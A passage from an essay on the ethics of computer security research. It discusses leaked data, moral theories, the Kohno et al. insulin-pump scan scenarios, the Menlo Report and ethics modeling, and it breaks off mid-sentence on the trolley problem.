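Poor and Davidson decided not to use stolen data that would have filled gaps in their study of Patreon, a website where people fund artists and other projects. They had been collecting the site's public pages when, in October 2015, hackers published the entire site, including private messages. Poor and Davidson could not reliably separate public material from private, and might have read private messages by accident. The users had not consented, and the researchers worried about legitimising a crime. They could also do their research without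 the stolen data.

A deontologist can accept some password studies and still think Poor and Davidson were right. A password without a name usually reveals little about its owner, although some people put personal details in their passwords. Private messages reveal far more. The researchers who republished leaked forum databases with private information still in them are much harder to defend. They wanted other scientists to be able to check their work, but criminals could download the same files.

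### Public data, complicity and future thefts

People whose data has leaked still have a right to privacy, which means that others shouldn't look even when looking has become easy. If the wind scatters a patient's letters along a street, the neighbours still shouldn't read them. Thomas and colleagues give the more extreme example of child abuse images, where each viewing counts as further abuse even though others have already seen the image. Researchers commonly defend using leaked data by saying that it is already public, which may settle the legal question. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) treats such studies as lawful at first sight, because the researchers took no part in the hack and the data was publicly available, but adds that research integrity requires more than lawfulness.

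Some objections to a study are weaker when its data is already public. Attackers already use leaked password lists, so a careful study of them adds little danger and may help defenders. But a study does new harm if the researchers invent a way to identify people in a public dataset that seemed anonymous.

Another objection is that anyone who uses stolen data becomes complicit in the theft. The Register (2021) reports a comparison with the debate over data from Nazi medical experiments. In one sense the objection is plainly false, because nobody can contribute to a theft that is already over. Bonneau analysed leaked passwords but held that researchers should never collect readable passwords themselves. That position is consistent if the main wrong is taking the data. It is harder to defend if the victims' complaint is that strangers have their data, because a researcher who keeps a copy then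 independently commits part of the same wrong.

In *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, Boustead and Herr advise researchers to consider how the data became public. This is useful because an official who leaks evidence of government wrongdoing may have a justification that a thief selling card numbers lacks. But a good motive for the leak doesn't remove the claims of private people whose names happen to be in the files.

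Using stolen data might also encourage more theft. This prediction needs evidence, and it is doubtful for most password thefts because criminals can make money from passwords whether or not academics study them. It is more plausible for the Carna scan of 2012, in which an anonymous person took control of 420,000 devices that had default passwords, used them to scan the internet, and published the results. Researchers who use such results give the next person a reason to hijack devices for a scan. Researchers also had little need of the Carna data, since they could have run better scans legally.

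Researchers may come to depend on thieves even if they do not encourage anyone to steal. Weir and colleagues noted that nobody could study passwords for bank accounts and other valuable targets until somebody leaked them, and called this a "mixed blessing".

### When duties conflict, or harm is only possible

The Kantian verdict on the job applications is firm partly because Kohno and colleagues treat duties as absolute, to sharpen the contrast with utilitarianism. The main objection to absolute duties is that they give no guidance when two of them conflict. Kant denied that this could happen, and separating negative from positive duties does prevent many conflicts. Researchers who delete the applications discriminate against nobody, so they need not choose between violating privacy and violating fairness. But suppose a team has promised a hospital to keep its findings confidential and has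 also promised the patients in the study to tell them of any danger. If the team finds a danger, it must break one of the promises. An absolutist can rightly say that the team should never have made both, but that doesn't tell the team which one to break.

Absolutists also have trouble with risk. If the duty not to injure people forbids every chance of injury, nobody may scan the internet or drive a car, but if it forbids only injury that is sure to happen, it allows far too much. A cut-off in between leads to strange results. Suppose researchers may not run more than a 1% risk of crashing somebody's device. In the invented scan of ten million devices, each probe had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash. A batch of 10,000 probes has a risk of just under 1%, so it is allowed. The whole scan has about a 99.995% chance of crashing at least one device, so it is forbidden, yet the team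 could complete it by running 1,000 allowed batches.

Some deontologists give up absolute duties. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross argues that breaking a promise to relieve somebody's distress can be right because helping is "more of a duty" in the circumstances, not because it produces more good. If keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, Ross would keep the promise. Ross called such duties *prima facie*. Many philosophers now call them *pro tanto*, meaning that a duty has real weight but another can outweigh it.

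On Ross's view, the researchers should weigh their duty to respect the applicants' privacy against their duty to help future applicants. The request for deletion strengthens the duty to respect privacy, and the possibility of testing the model with invented applications weakens the case for using the files. A small risk of breaking a duty can count for less than a certainty of breaking it, and the team can weigh the risk of the whole scan rather than of each batch. If the researchers break a duty because another outweighs it, they may still owe an apology or compensation. However, Ross gives no method for weighing duties, so a researcher who wants the data can always conclude that the duty to help is more important.

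Other deontologists accept what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls threshold constraints, which forbid an act unless it would prevent enough harm. A fixed threshold is a set amount of harm that the act must prevent more than. A sliding threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so the harm prevented must exceed that seriousness multiplied by k, a number well above one. Suppose k is 50 and the researchers would wrong 10,000 applicants by one unit each. The study must then prevent more than 500,000 units of harm, whereas a utilitarian would require only that it prevent more than 10,000. For uncertain harms, the researchers could use expected values.

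Any particular threshold is hard to justify, and a fixed one can have perverse effects. Suppose researchers may open a stolen hospital database only if this would protect at least 1,000 patients, and an attack threatens 999. If one more patient were in danger, the researchers would be allowed to save them all. A sliding threshold avoids the worst of these effects, but it may amount to consequentialism with a heavy penalty for the wrongs one does oneself. That seems to me an acceptable description of what careful researchers do, but it gives up the idea that some wrongs cannot be added together.

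In T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person's objection is considered separately instead of being added to other people's. An applicant could object to a principle that lets researchers study stolen job applications against the applicants' wishes, because it takes away their privacy. But someone whom the hiring system rejects because of race could object to a principle that forbids the study, and losing a job may be worse than having an unnamed researcher read one's file. The applicant's objection becomes much stronger if the researchers could expose the bias in another way. So under Scanlon's test, unlike the absolute Kantian one, whether the study is permissible depends on whether the researchers need the files.

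Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to judge risky studies by comparing people's objections before or after anyone knows who will be hurt. Comparing them afterwards would make very few risky activities permissible, because a person killed by a scan has a stronger objection than anyone whose password it protects. Beforehand, most people have little reason to reject careful scanning, because they face a tiny risk and share the protection. But a patient with a fragile medical device faces a larger risk, and could reasonably reject a principle that lets researchers scan hospital networks without first testing for crashes. The patient would find it harder to reject a principle that requires those tests and excludes any network where a crash could injure someone.

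## Judging the researcher: character, motive and luck

Suppose two teams run the same laboratory tests before they scan hospital networks. One team tests because it is worried about the patients, and the other because it knows reviewers will ask about testing. The patients are equally safe, but virtue ethicists still see a difference, because the second team would have no reason to test if nobody were going to ask.

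The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways for certain reasons. Researchers who report their results truthfully only because they fear exposure are therefore not yet honest. Virtue also comes in degrees, and most decent people have blind spots, so someone who is scrupulous about data may be careless with other people's servers.

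A researcher needs *practical wisdom* (Greek *phronesis*) as well as good intentions. This is the ability to see what matters in a situation and to do the good one intends, and it usually comes with experience. Adults are to blame for ignorance caused by thoughtlessness or recklessness, or by assuming that what suits them suits everyone. For example, a researcher whose own laptop often crashes harmlessly may assume that a crash is harmless on any computer.

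Virtue ethicists disagree about what makes an act right. For Linda Zagzebski, an act is wrong if a practically wise person would characteristically not do it. Michael Slote judges an act by the actual motives of the person doing it. Christine Swanton judges it by whether it achieves the aim of a virtue, so a generous act has to benefit somebody. She also describes a lenient standard on which an act is right unless it is vicious overall, which is close to what "permissible" means here.

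### Virtues for security work

In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor proposes twelve virtues for living with new technology. Each could change what a security researcher decides, though they are not specific to security.

| Virtue | A decision it might change |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Report the crashes a scan caused as well as the flaws it found |
| Self-control | Stop opening records once the flaw is certain |
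| Humility | Ask hospital technicians what a probe might break |
| Justice | Don't choose test subjects because they are unlikely to complain |
| Courage | Warn a company that may sue |
| Empathy and care | Find out what a warning will do to the person who receives it |
| Civility | Answer network staff who complain, and work with them |
| Flexibility | Redesign or drop a study when the pilot goes badly |
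| Perspective | Consider people who will never hear of the study |
| Magnanimity | Give up a publication when others would pay too much for it |
| Technomoral wisdom | Judge which of these matters most in the case at hand |

*An Exploration of the Technomoral Virtues*, a college course portfolio, explains that honesty in Vallor's sense includes both telling the truth and skill in communicating it reliably and appropriately. An honest researcher can therefore wait until the patch is ready before blogging about a flaw.

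According to *Cybersecurity Ethics*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Mary Manjikian's textbook examines each issue under virtue ethics, deontology and utilitarianism. Her conditions for ethical surveillance include that the targets know about it and can opt out, and that its purpose is safety. If the same conditions applied to scans, a team that scanned only to get a paper accepted would fail the safety condition, even if its scan were identical to a well-meaning team's.

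Nobody learns judgement from a table, which is a good reason to teach it through cases. *An Introduction to Cybersecurity Ethics* (Vallor, 2018), a teaching module, includes case studies for students with no training in philosophy.

### Care for particular people

*Care ethics* starts from relationships in which people depend on one another, and focuses on what a particular person needs. Some philosophers treat it as a kind of virtue ethics and others as a separate theory. Kohno and colleagues group some versions of it with theories aimed at freeing people from oppression, partly by letting those with less power lead the decision-making.

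Suppose researchers studying intimate partner violence can detect an app that abusers secretly install on their partners' phones. Warning the phone's owner could be dangerous, because the abuser may be reading the phone too and may become violent when a warning appears or the app stops reporting. A consequentialist would count that danger, but researchers may not know about it unless they first talk to survivors and the people who support them. A care ethicist would begin by talking to them. The survivor would then decide whether and when to remove the app, with somebody available to help afterwards.

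Kohno and colleagues considered writing a dilemma about data from victims of such violence, but found that it needed too much background to explain briefly. Researchers who lack that background are poorly equipped to decide for a survivor. Care ethics is less helpful for a scan of ten million devices, because the team can't know the owners individually. The team can still ask what sort of person depends on a device that might crash.

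### The scan that crashed insulin pumps

Kohno and colleagues wrote a series of scenarios, E1 to E9, about a scan of this kind. University researchers find a serious flaw in web server software and help its maintainers release a patch. They also scan the internet once a week to count vulnerable servers, starting before they tell the maintainers and stopping eight weeks after the patch comes out. The counts fill one short section of a paper they submit to a conference.

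The reviewers realise that the scans could crash the controllers of hospital insulin pumps. One of them asks a local hospital and learns that its pumps crashed every week at exactly the times of the scans. The authors didn't know this, but proper testing would have shown them that their scanner could crash computers. The reviewers agree that the scans were wrong, that the paper is valuable, and that it doesn't need the counts.

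In E1 the reviewers must either reject the paper or accept it as it is. In E2 they can accept it if the authors cut the counts. E3 adds the option of printing the whole paper with a first-page note from the reviewers explaining what was wrong.

The case for publishing is that rejection can't undo the crashes, and other teams could learn from the mistake. The case against is that publication is a reward, and other teams will notice if careless researchers receive it. Cutting the counts denies the authors some credit, but it also hides the mistake and teaches them that they can run such scans if they keep quiet. Adding a critical note keeps the mistake visible, though an ambitious team might accept one in exchange for a publication.

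The patients' rights give little reason to suppress the counts. The patients' complaint is about the crashes, and reading a count of vulnerable servers doesn't violate their rights again, because it reveals nothing about them. By contrast, researchers who keep stolen job applications continue to violate the applicants' privacy.

So the case against publishing depends mainly on incentives. Suppose the counts would prevent 4,000 units of harm and a careless scan does 10,000 units on average. Publishing then does more harm than good only if it leads to more than 0.4 further careless scans. The number of further scans is guesswork, but it must depend on whether other teams could have avoided the mistake, because refusing to publish can't deter an accident that nobody could foresee.

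The best option for E3, which Kohno and colleagues don't list, is for the researchers to cut the counts but describe the scan, the crashes and their mistake. They would then get no credit for the tainted result, and readers would still get the warning. Whatever happens to the paper, somebody should also tell other hospitals and the pump's maker at once, because another team's scan could crash the same pumps.

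### Same scan, different authors

In the later scenarios, the reviewers have all the options of E3, and the conference asks the authors for more information. The authors did not know about the insulin pumps in any of these scenarios.

| Scenario | What the authors expected | Why they went ahead | What else is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | No crashes, after extensive tests and outside advice | To count vulnerable servers | The pumps have an unusual property that only specialists would know |
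| E5 | Perhaps some minor crashes | They felt a duty to find and warn operators | Many operators install the patch because of the warnings |
| E6 | Perhaps a few crashes, which they thought acceptable | To improve the paper's chances | Nothing |
| E7 | As in E6 | As in E6 | A programming error slows the scan, and nothing crashes |
| E8 | As in E6 | As in E6 | Publishing the counts would push more operators to install the patch |
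| E9 | As in E6, without seeing the moral significance of crashes | As in E6 | The authors deeply regret the scan |

The researchers in E4 did what a practically wise person would have done. They set up a complaints page at the address the scans came from, but mistakes by the pumps' operators kept any complaint from reaching them. The scan was not wrong on Zagzebski's account, while on Swanton's it did not achieve what care aims at but was not vicious. On either account, the reviewers have no good reason to punish the researchers and should ask only that the paper explain the danger.

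E5 and E6 differ mainly in motive. Slote's theory condemns the scan in E6 but may approve the one in E5, which is odd from the point of view of a patient whose pump has stopped. Slote could answer that people who cared enough about strangers would have asked which computers might crash. That is a fair answer, but it makes the researchers in E5 partly to blame too. They also knew of the risk but left this out of their submission for lack of space, although little else seems to have been more important to include.

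The researchers who ran the scan in E6 were at fault because they let their desire to publish determine how much risk strangers should bear. They told themselves, conveniently, that a few more crashes wouldn't matter because computers crash all the time. Wanting a publication did not itself make the scan wrong, since plenty of careful research is ambitious.

E8 gives the reviewers more reason to publish. If only the counts will persuade operators to install the patch, withholding them leaves many users exposed in order to discipline a few authors. The reviewers should publish the counts with a note, unless a public warning outside the conference would work equally well. Such a warning would protect users without rewarding the authors.

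### The lucky team

The researchers in E7 did everything that those in E6 did, for the same reasons, but a bug in their program saved the pumps. Many people would blame them less. That reaction conflicts with the Control Principle, the idea that we may judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Luck*, 2004).

*Moral luck* occurs when we can correctly judge someone for something that depends significantly on factors they don't control. Bernard Williams introduced the term, and Thomas Nagel wrote a reply that distinguished four kinds:

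- *Resultant luck* is luck in how things turn out, as in E6 and E7.
- *Circumstantial luck* is luck in the situations people face. A team whose topic never calls for a scan never gets the chance to run a reckless one.
- *Constitutive luck* is luck in one's character, which depends partly on who taught you.
- *Causal luck* is luck in the earlier events that determine what people do, which leads to the problem of free will.

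Consequentialists who judge by actual outcomes could condemn the scan in E6 and approve the one in E7. Those who judge by expected outcomes treat the two alike, but they must decide whose expectations count. By the authors' estimate, the scan might have been worth a few harmless crashes. The sensible standard is what the authors would have expected after reasonable checks.

Kantians also treat the two teams alike. Kant wrote that a good will would shine "like a jewel" even if it achieved nothing, and by the same reasoning a careless team deserves no credit for a fortunate bug. Slote and Zagzebski would agree, because the teams have the same motives and a wise person would have run neither scan.

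The E6 researchers still seem to have something extra to answer for. Michael Zimmerman explains this by separating how much people are to blame from how many things they are to blame for. The E6 researchers are responsible for crashed pumps and the E7 researchers are not, but the two groups are equally blameworthy. This seems right. It means that the E6 researchers owe the hospital an apology and help, but reviewers should treat the two papers the same way.

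Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* supports the common view that luck can make a person more blameworthy. It discusses two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. Some philosophers also argue that if the driver who kills should blame himself more, others have good reason to blame him more too.

Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own is closer to E4. We would think it strange if the driver felt only what a bystander feels. Williams called the appropriate feeling *agent-regret*, which often includes a wish to make amends. Susan Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the results of what one does, beyond what justice demands. The researchers in E4 would show this virtue by helping hospitals protect their pumps, even though they did nothing wrong.

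Experiments by Kneer and Machery give reviewers a reason to distrust their reactions. People who compared two cases that differed only in outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they assumed the agent had been more negligent. Reviewers normally see one paper at a time, so they are likely to find the unlucky E4 careless and to overlook how reckless E7 was.

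### Does virtue ethics give a verdict?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* states the common objection that virtue ethics gives no clear guidance beyond telling people to act as a virtuous person would. That advice is unlikely to help a team that is unsure whether to scan.

Virtue ethicists such as Rosalind Hursthouse reply that words for virtues and vices already supply rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is irresponsible". There are many words for vices, and some are quite specific. The scan in E6 was incautious, presumptuous and self-serving, which is a clear enough verdict.

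The reply works less well when virtues conflict. In the case of the unpatchable implant that nobody will ever attack, honesty is a reason to tell the patients, but compassion may be a reason not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a wise person doesn't hide a hurtful truth from someone who really needs to know it. But people disagree about whether these patients need to know. Deontologists have the same difficulty when duties conflict, so this isn't a reason to prefer their theory.

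A deeper problem is that virtue may not explain why an act is wrong. The scan seems careless because it endangered patients, which suggests that the danger, rather than the carelessness, makes it wrong. If so, virtue ethicists need some account of harm or rights before they can judge a study.

Defenders can still claim that virtue ethics addresses negligence and self-deception more directly than other theories do. A consequentialist can condemn habits that lead to harm, and a deontologist can require people to take care. But both usually begin with a description of the choice, including its risks, and the researchers in E6 went wrong while they were writing that description. A rule that requires researchers to estimate the harm doesn't help those who are content with the first convenient estimate. They need to want to know the answer, even if it means giving up the paper.

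### What a paper reveals about its authors

According to Kohno and colleagues, reviewers apply virtue ethics when they ask whether the authors realised that they might have caused harm. A paper is poor evidence of what its authors realised. The submissions in E4, E5 and E6 could look identical, and the reviewers learned of the differences only because the conference asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against crediting someone with a virtue because of a single act, especially without knowing the reasons for it, and the same caution should apply to vices.

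A thoughtful ethics section proves little, since authors know that reviewers will read it. Facts that took effort to produce or are easy to check, such as test records and the date when the authors first told the maintainers, are better evidence of how carefully the team conducted that study. Reviewers can't determine whether the team's members are good people, and they rarely need to.

The regret in E9 is similar. It may be sincere, but the authors expressed it when their paper was at risk. It is a reason to expect better of them next time, but not a reason to think the scan was permissible.

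Scenario F is a better test of character, because the researchers could hide their mistake without being found out. The conference has rejected the paper from E1, and they now agree that the scans were wrong. They can send the paper to another conference, whose reviewers will never hear what happened. Kohno and colleagues give them four options: abandon the paper, resubmit it unchanged, remove the counts and pretend the scans never happened, or keep the counts and explain the mistake.

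Resubmitting the paper unchanged would be dishonest now that the authors know about the pumps. Abandoning it would deprive readers of the other findings, which they need. An honest person doesn't have to publish every result, but removing the counts without explaining why would hide a known danger from hospitals and from other teams that run scans. The authors should explain the mistake, whether or not they include the counts, and accept that the second conference may reject the paper for it.

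## Working principles: the Belmont and Menlo reports

A conference committee that has a week to decide about the insulin-pump paper can't first settle whether Kant was right about morality, but it may not need to, because people who hold different moral theories can support the same rule. A utilitarian and a Kantian both want researchers to ask volunteers for permission, the utilitarian because people who expect tricks stop volunteering, and the Kantian because nobody may use a person merely as a means.

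*Principlism* is reasoning from a few mid-level principles that supporters of rival ethical theories can accept. The best-known version, in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (first published in 1979), has four principles: respect for autonomy (people's right to run their own lives), non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Committees like such lists because members with different theories, or none, can discuss a case in the same terms. Kohno and colleagues point out that researchers can apply such a list without first becoming ethicists.

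### From Belmont to Menlo

American review boards use the three principles for research on human subjects in the Belmont Report (1979). Congress set up the commission that wrote it after the public learned in 1972 that US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis in order to study the disease. *Respect for persons* means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who can't decide. *Beneficence* means balancing the probable harm of the research against its probable benefit. *Justice* means choosing subjects and sharing out the burdens and benefits fairly.

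US government departments later adopted a regulation, the Common Rule, that defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data, by intervening or interacting with them, or identifiable private information. This definition fits a drug trial well, but on a literal reading it excludes the patients whose insulin pumps the scan crashed, because the team obtained no data about them.

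Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) adapted Belmont to computing in *The Menlo Report*. They proposed asking whether a study could harm people, not only whether people are its subjects. They also made respect for law and public interest a separate principle, which they thought Belmont had only implied under beneficence.

| Principle | What it requires | What Menlo changed | Theory behind it |
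|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Voluntary, informed participation; protection for people who can't decide | Extends to people whom a study affects without studying them, and to the systems and data they depend on | Mainly Kantian deontology |
| Beneficence | Do no harm; maximise probable benefits and minimise probable harms | Covers every stakeholder, and includes plans for limiting harm that does occur | Mainly consequentialism |
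| Justice | Fair selection of subjects; fair shares of burdens and benefits | Warns against targeting people for convenience, or for their technical competence | Mainly deontology |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law; be open about methods and results; answer for them | New as a separate principle | Both: a duty to obey the law, and the good effects of public trust |

The last column is a simplification. Kohno and colleagues trace the Belmont principles to both consequentialism and deontology. Beneficence, for example, combines a negative duty, "do no harm", with a consequentialist aim, "maximise benefits". If researchers could help ten people by harming one, the two halves would lead to opposite conclusions. Beauchamp and Childress avoid this by making non-maleficence a separate principle, but they then have to explain how to resolve conflicts between it and beneficence.

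Virtue ethics has no row, but it somewhat influenced the Menlo Report. Under the report, researchers should ideally meet the standard of a "reasonable researcher", who has the knowledge, attention and judgement that the community requires. The report also borrows an account of integrity from the legal scholar Stephen Carter, in which people work out what is right, act on it even when it harms their own interests, and say openly that they are doing so. The researchers in scenario E6, who ran the scan to improve their paper's chances, failed at the first step.

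### Who wrote the Menlo Report, and what became of it

For *Ethics governance development*, Finn and Shilton (2023) interviewed 11 of the 15 people whom the Menlo Report names as participants. Work on the report began in 2009 as an offshoot of PREDICT, a US Department of Homeland Security programme that helped researchers share records of real network traffic. The organisers held their ethics workshops a day before or after PREDICT meetings, so most attendees were network and security researchers. One participant remembered about 50 people at the first workshops, 40 of them computer scientists. The organisers approached ethics scholars, but none volunteered. No social scientists or representatives of the public helped write the report, and neither did the researchers whose studies had caused the most concern.

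The Menlo group borrowed Belmont's principles instead of asking which principles would suit computing best. Some participants doubted that these applied to people who work "with bytes". A researcher who favoured the principles answered that one could say the same of a doctor who works only with blood samples.

The fourth principle, which joins law and public interest, was a compromise. Some members thought network data should count as data about people. Others feared that this would bring in burdensome reviews, and thought existing law was enough. Law and public interest can conflict, and if they do, the Menlo Report tells researchers to have an ethically defensible justification and accept the consequences, but leaves them to judge what is defensible.

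This suggests where the principles may have gaps, though it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a narrow group can write a good list. Belmont was written with identifiable patients in mind, and some Menlo participants worried that its approach misses harm to the public at large. One of them observed that criminals read security research and change their behaviour in response, whereas cancer doesn't respond to what medical journals publish.

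The Department of Homeland Security put the draft out for public comment in its *Submission for Review and Comment* (2011) and received 16 replies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in a statement that PogoWasRight reposted, objected that the principles were non-binding and gave individuals few rights. It wanted the department to follow federal privacy laws instead. The department never finished turning the principles into a regulation, so they remained non-binding.

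A year after the final version of the Menlo Report, Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013) published a companion, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, that works through 20 cases. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that the department has since archived the Menlo Report without naming a replacement. The principles get whatever force they have mainly from conferences that refer authors to them, so the archiving matters less. Three of the four leading conferences did so in 2024, and a University of Edinburgh course on security ethics also points students to them. But an archived document won't keep up with the field, and some computer scientists had warned the Menlo group that norms would change from year to year.

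### When principles clash

Kohno and colleagues say that anyone who applies principles to security must first make them concrete, and also needs rules for which one takes priority when they conflict.

Making a principle concrete is called *specification*. "Respect persons" is too general for a scanning team to follow directly, so the team might specify it as "stop scanning any address whose operator objects." But it could also specify it as "scan no address until its operator agrees," which would make most large scans impossible, and the principle doesn't determine which version is right.

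Deciding which principle takes priority is even harder. In the case of the unpatchable implant, respect for persons favours telling the patients, while beneficence favours silence. The Menlo Report does not rank the principles, and a fixed ranking would work badly. Always putting respect for persons first would forbid researchers to glance at one stranger's file name even to save a hospital, while always putting beneficence first would let them ignore a person's refusal whenever a study was useful enough.

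The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 for a view they were attacking. They argued that a principle such as justice works like a chapter heading, which reminds people of a topic but doesn't specify what to do. The Menlo Report's principle of justice, for example, calls for distributing the benefits of research according to need, effort, societal contribution and merit. Suppose a team has time to help only one network with a new defence. A hospital may need it most, a group of volunteers may have worked hardest to secure its network, and a public library may do the most for its town. The principle gives the team a reason to help each of them but no way to choose between them.

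Clouser and Gert also complained that the principles come from rival theories and that nothing connects them. People may therefore think they have derived a verdict from the principles when they have relied on something else.

Beauchamp and Childress accept that principles alone don't settle cases. They say people should specify the principles as far as they can, then balance any that still conflict. They allow someone to override a principle only with a good reason, a realistic chance of achieving the aim, and no morally better alternative. That person must also infringe the principle no more than necessary, limit the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially. Beauchamp and Childress add that their critics' own moral rules need specifying too.

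This is a better answer than Ross's because the conditions rule some choices out, whereas Ross gave no method for weighing duties. Keeping the stolen job applications, for instance, fails the condition about alternatives if invented ones would work as well. The conditions help much less with the implant, where Kohno and colleagues deliberately removed every third option. Real studies usually have third options, so principlism is more useful in practice than the hardest dilemmas suggest. Clouser and Gert are still right that a team can write a paragraph under each of four headings and never find out whether its study is permissible.

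### Listing the stakeholders

Researchers can't apply any of these principles until they know whom a study could affect. Davis and colleagues describe how to find out, in roughly these steps:

1. List possible stakeholders as soon as the team has a research question.
2. List them again after choosing the methods, because methods expose people in different ways.
3. Separate direct stakeholders from indirect ones.
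4. For each group, describe what the research process could do to them, and then what publication could do.
5. Change the design where necessary, and update the list when the study changes.

Who a study puts at risk depends partly on its method. Davis and colleagues compare two ways of studying the security of a software supply chain, the outside code that goes into a product. Analysing widely used packages may reveal flaws that put users at risk, while interviewing developers puts the developers at risk, because their employers may recognise who described the company's bad practices.

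Davis and colleagues use a tool for testing the networking software inside small devices as their worked example. The team built the tool after studying 61 reported vulnerabilities in six such programs. It lists the programs' maintainers, the research team and adversaries as direct stakeholders. The indirect stakeholders are the companies that build the software into products, the people who use those products, and the wider public.

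Their general table puts adversaries among the indirect stakeholders, so the line between the two groups is not firm. This matters little if nobody is left out. A more serious limit is that the list doesn't show how much weight each stakeholder's interests should get. Adversaries are on it because of what they may do to everyone else, and a team that gave a burglar's interests the same weight as a patient's would have misunderstood the list's purpose.

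### Ethics modeling

Kohno and colleagues propose a fuller procedure called *ethics modeling*. It borrows from threat modeling, in which security engineers list what a system has to protect and who might attack it. Researchers first list the stakeholders, then each one's *assets*, meaning anything valuable to them that the decision might affect. For every possible decision and every asset, they write down the benefits and harms, and the rights that the decision would support or violate. They do this once assuming that no adversary appears, and again assuming that one does.

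Suppose researchers discover that a brand of electronic door lock sends an unencrypted message over the building's Wi-Fi each time the door is opened, including the name of the person whose code opened it. They want to know how many rooms in a student hall have this lock, so they plan to record all the hall's Wi-Fi traffic for a week and search it for these messages.

| Stakeholder | Asset | Without an adversary | With an adversary | Rights |
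|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with the lock | Record of when they come and go | No tangible harm; more safety if the maker repairs the lock | A thief who copies the recording learns when rooms are empty | Privacy violated either way; safety also threatened by the thief |
| Their guests | Record of whom they visit | No tangible harm | A jealous former partner learns where they spent the night | Privacy violated either way |
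| Other residents | The rest of their traffic | No tangible harm and no benefit | The thief learns which websites they use | Privacy violated either way |
| Network staff | Working time | An afternoon spent helping | Days spent dealing with the theft | Control of their network, respected only if the team asks |
| The lock's maker | Reputation | Bad publicity, but a chance to repair | Blame for burglaries | Fair and accurate reporting |
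| The researchers | Careers | A publication | Blame for losing the recording | Freedom to do research |

The adversary column makes the plan look much worse. Anyone in the hall could already collect these messages, but the team would put a week of them into one file that a thief could copy from another country. A program that counted the locks and immediately discarded each message would remove most of that danger. A deontologist might still object, because the program would inspect the traffic of people who had never heard of the study.

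The researchers could instead ask the housing office how many locks it bought. This is better than either kind of monitoring, but researchers wouldn't find it by filling in the table. With six rows, three options, two kinds of entry and two assumptions about adversaries, the complete model would have 72 entries, while asking the office would take one phone call. A sensible team would look for simpler alternatives before filling in the table.

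The table also omits the law. Finn and Shilton describe how Paul Ohm, a legal scholar, and two computer scientists warned in 2007 that some researchers who measured network traffic might be breaking American wiretapping law. The Menlo Report's fourth principle would prompt the team to check whether its study breaks the law, which is a good reason to use the principles and the table together.

### What researchers write, and how they decide

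Few published papers show reasoning of this kind. Of the 1,154 conference papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed, 315 discussed ethics, 270 of them in a dedicated section. Only 36 papers named the Menlo Report, although 251 discussed something the reviewers could match to one of its principles.

| Menlo principle | What the reviewers looked for | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Balancing or reducing risks | 159 |
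| Beneficence | Confidentiality | 110 |
| Respect for persons | Informed consent | 89 |
| Respect for persons | Protection of vulnerable people | 11 |
| Justice | Payment of participants | 79 |
| Justice | Fairness and equity | 18 |
| Law and public interest | Compliance with laws | 56 |

Balancing risks was the most common topic, but 86% of all the papers did not mention it. Papers also addressed justice less than the table suggests. Paying survey participants is fair to them but does nothing for the strangers who bear the risks of a scan, and only 18 papers discussed fairness more broadly. The gap between 36 and 251 is also hard to interpret. Some of the 251 teams may have taken their ideas from the Menlo Report without citing it, while others may have followed their university's rules, which are often based on the Belmont Report.

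In 24 interviews by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, most researchers found ethics hard to define and tended to describe it as weighing possible harm against possible benefit. Some also ruled out certain actions whatever the benefit. One researcher would never mislead people about taking part in a study, believing that everybody has a right to know.

The interviewees often relied on instinct. One traced their sense of fairness to childhood and had never studied it. Another, who had written some of the field's first ethics sections, recalled reading a little philosophy and picking the structure that matched how the team already saw the world. This comes uncomfortably close to choosing a theory to justify a study one has already decided to do, which Kohno and colleagues warn against.

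The count of papers that did not discuss ethics is fairly reliable for the four leading conferences of 2024. It may not hold for smaller conferences or other years, and it can't include studies that researchers abandoned on ethical grounds, which several interviewees said they had done. After the first 460 papers, only one person classified each paper, though the lead author checked a random tenth of the total. The reviewers may also have missed ethical reasoning phrased in unfamiliar terms.

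The interviews are weaker evidence of what is typical. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recruited people through their own professional network, and anyone who agrees to an interview about ethics probably cares about it more than most. All the participants came from the United States, Japan or Europe, because researchers invited from places such as India, Qatar and Hong Kong did not reply. The interviewees may also have made their own conduct sound better than it was. Still, if even this group relied heavily on instinct, their less interested colleagues are probably no more systematic.

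Researchers' instincts can be good, particularly after long experience. But most interviewees had no formal training in ethics and had learned from advisers, colleagues and their own work. A student whose adviser has poor judgement needs another way to learn what a "reasonable researcher" would do, and most published papers don't help.

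## What to do when the theories disagree

Ethics training would not remove every disagreement between researchers, because people who have studied ethics for decades also reach opposite verdicts on the same case. Philosophers examine such conflicts with short invented scenarios, the most famous of which involve a runaway tram.

### The trolley problem

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two people who could each save five lives by causing one death. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five workmen to a track with one. A judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless somebody is punished for a crime, and could satisfy them by having an innocent man executed. Most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge must not frame anybody, although the numbers are the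 same.

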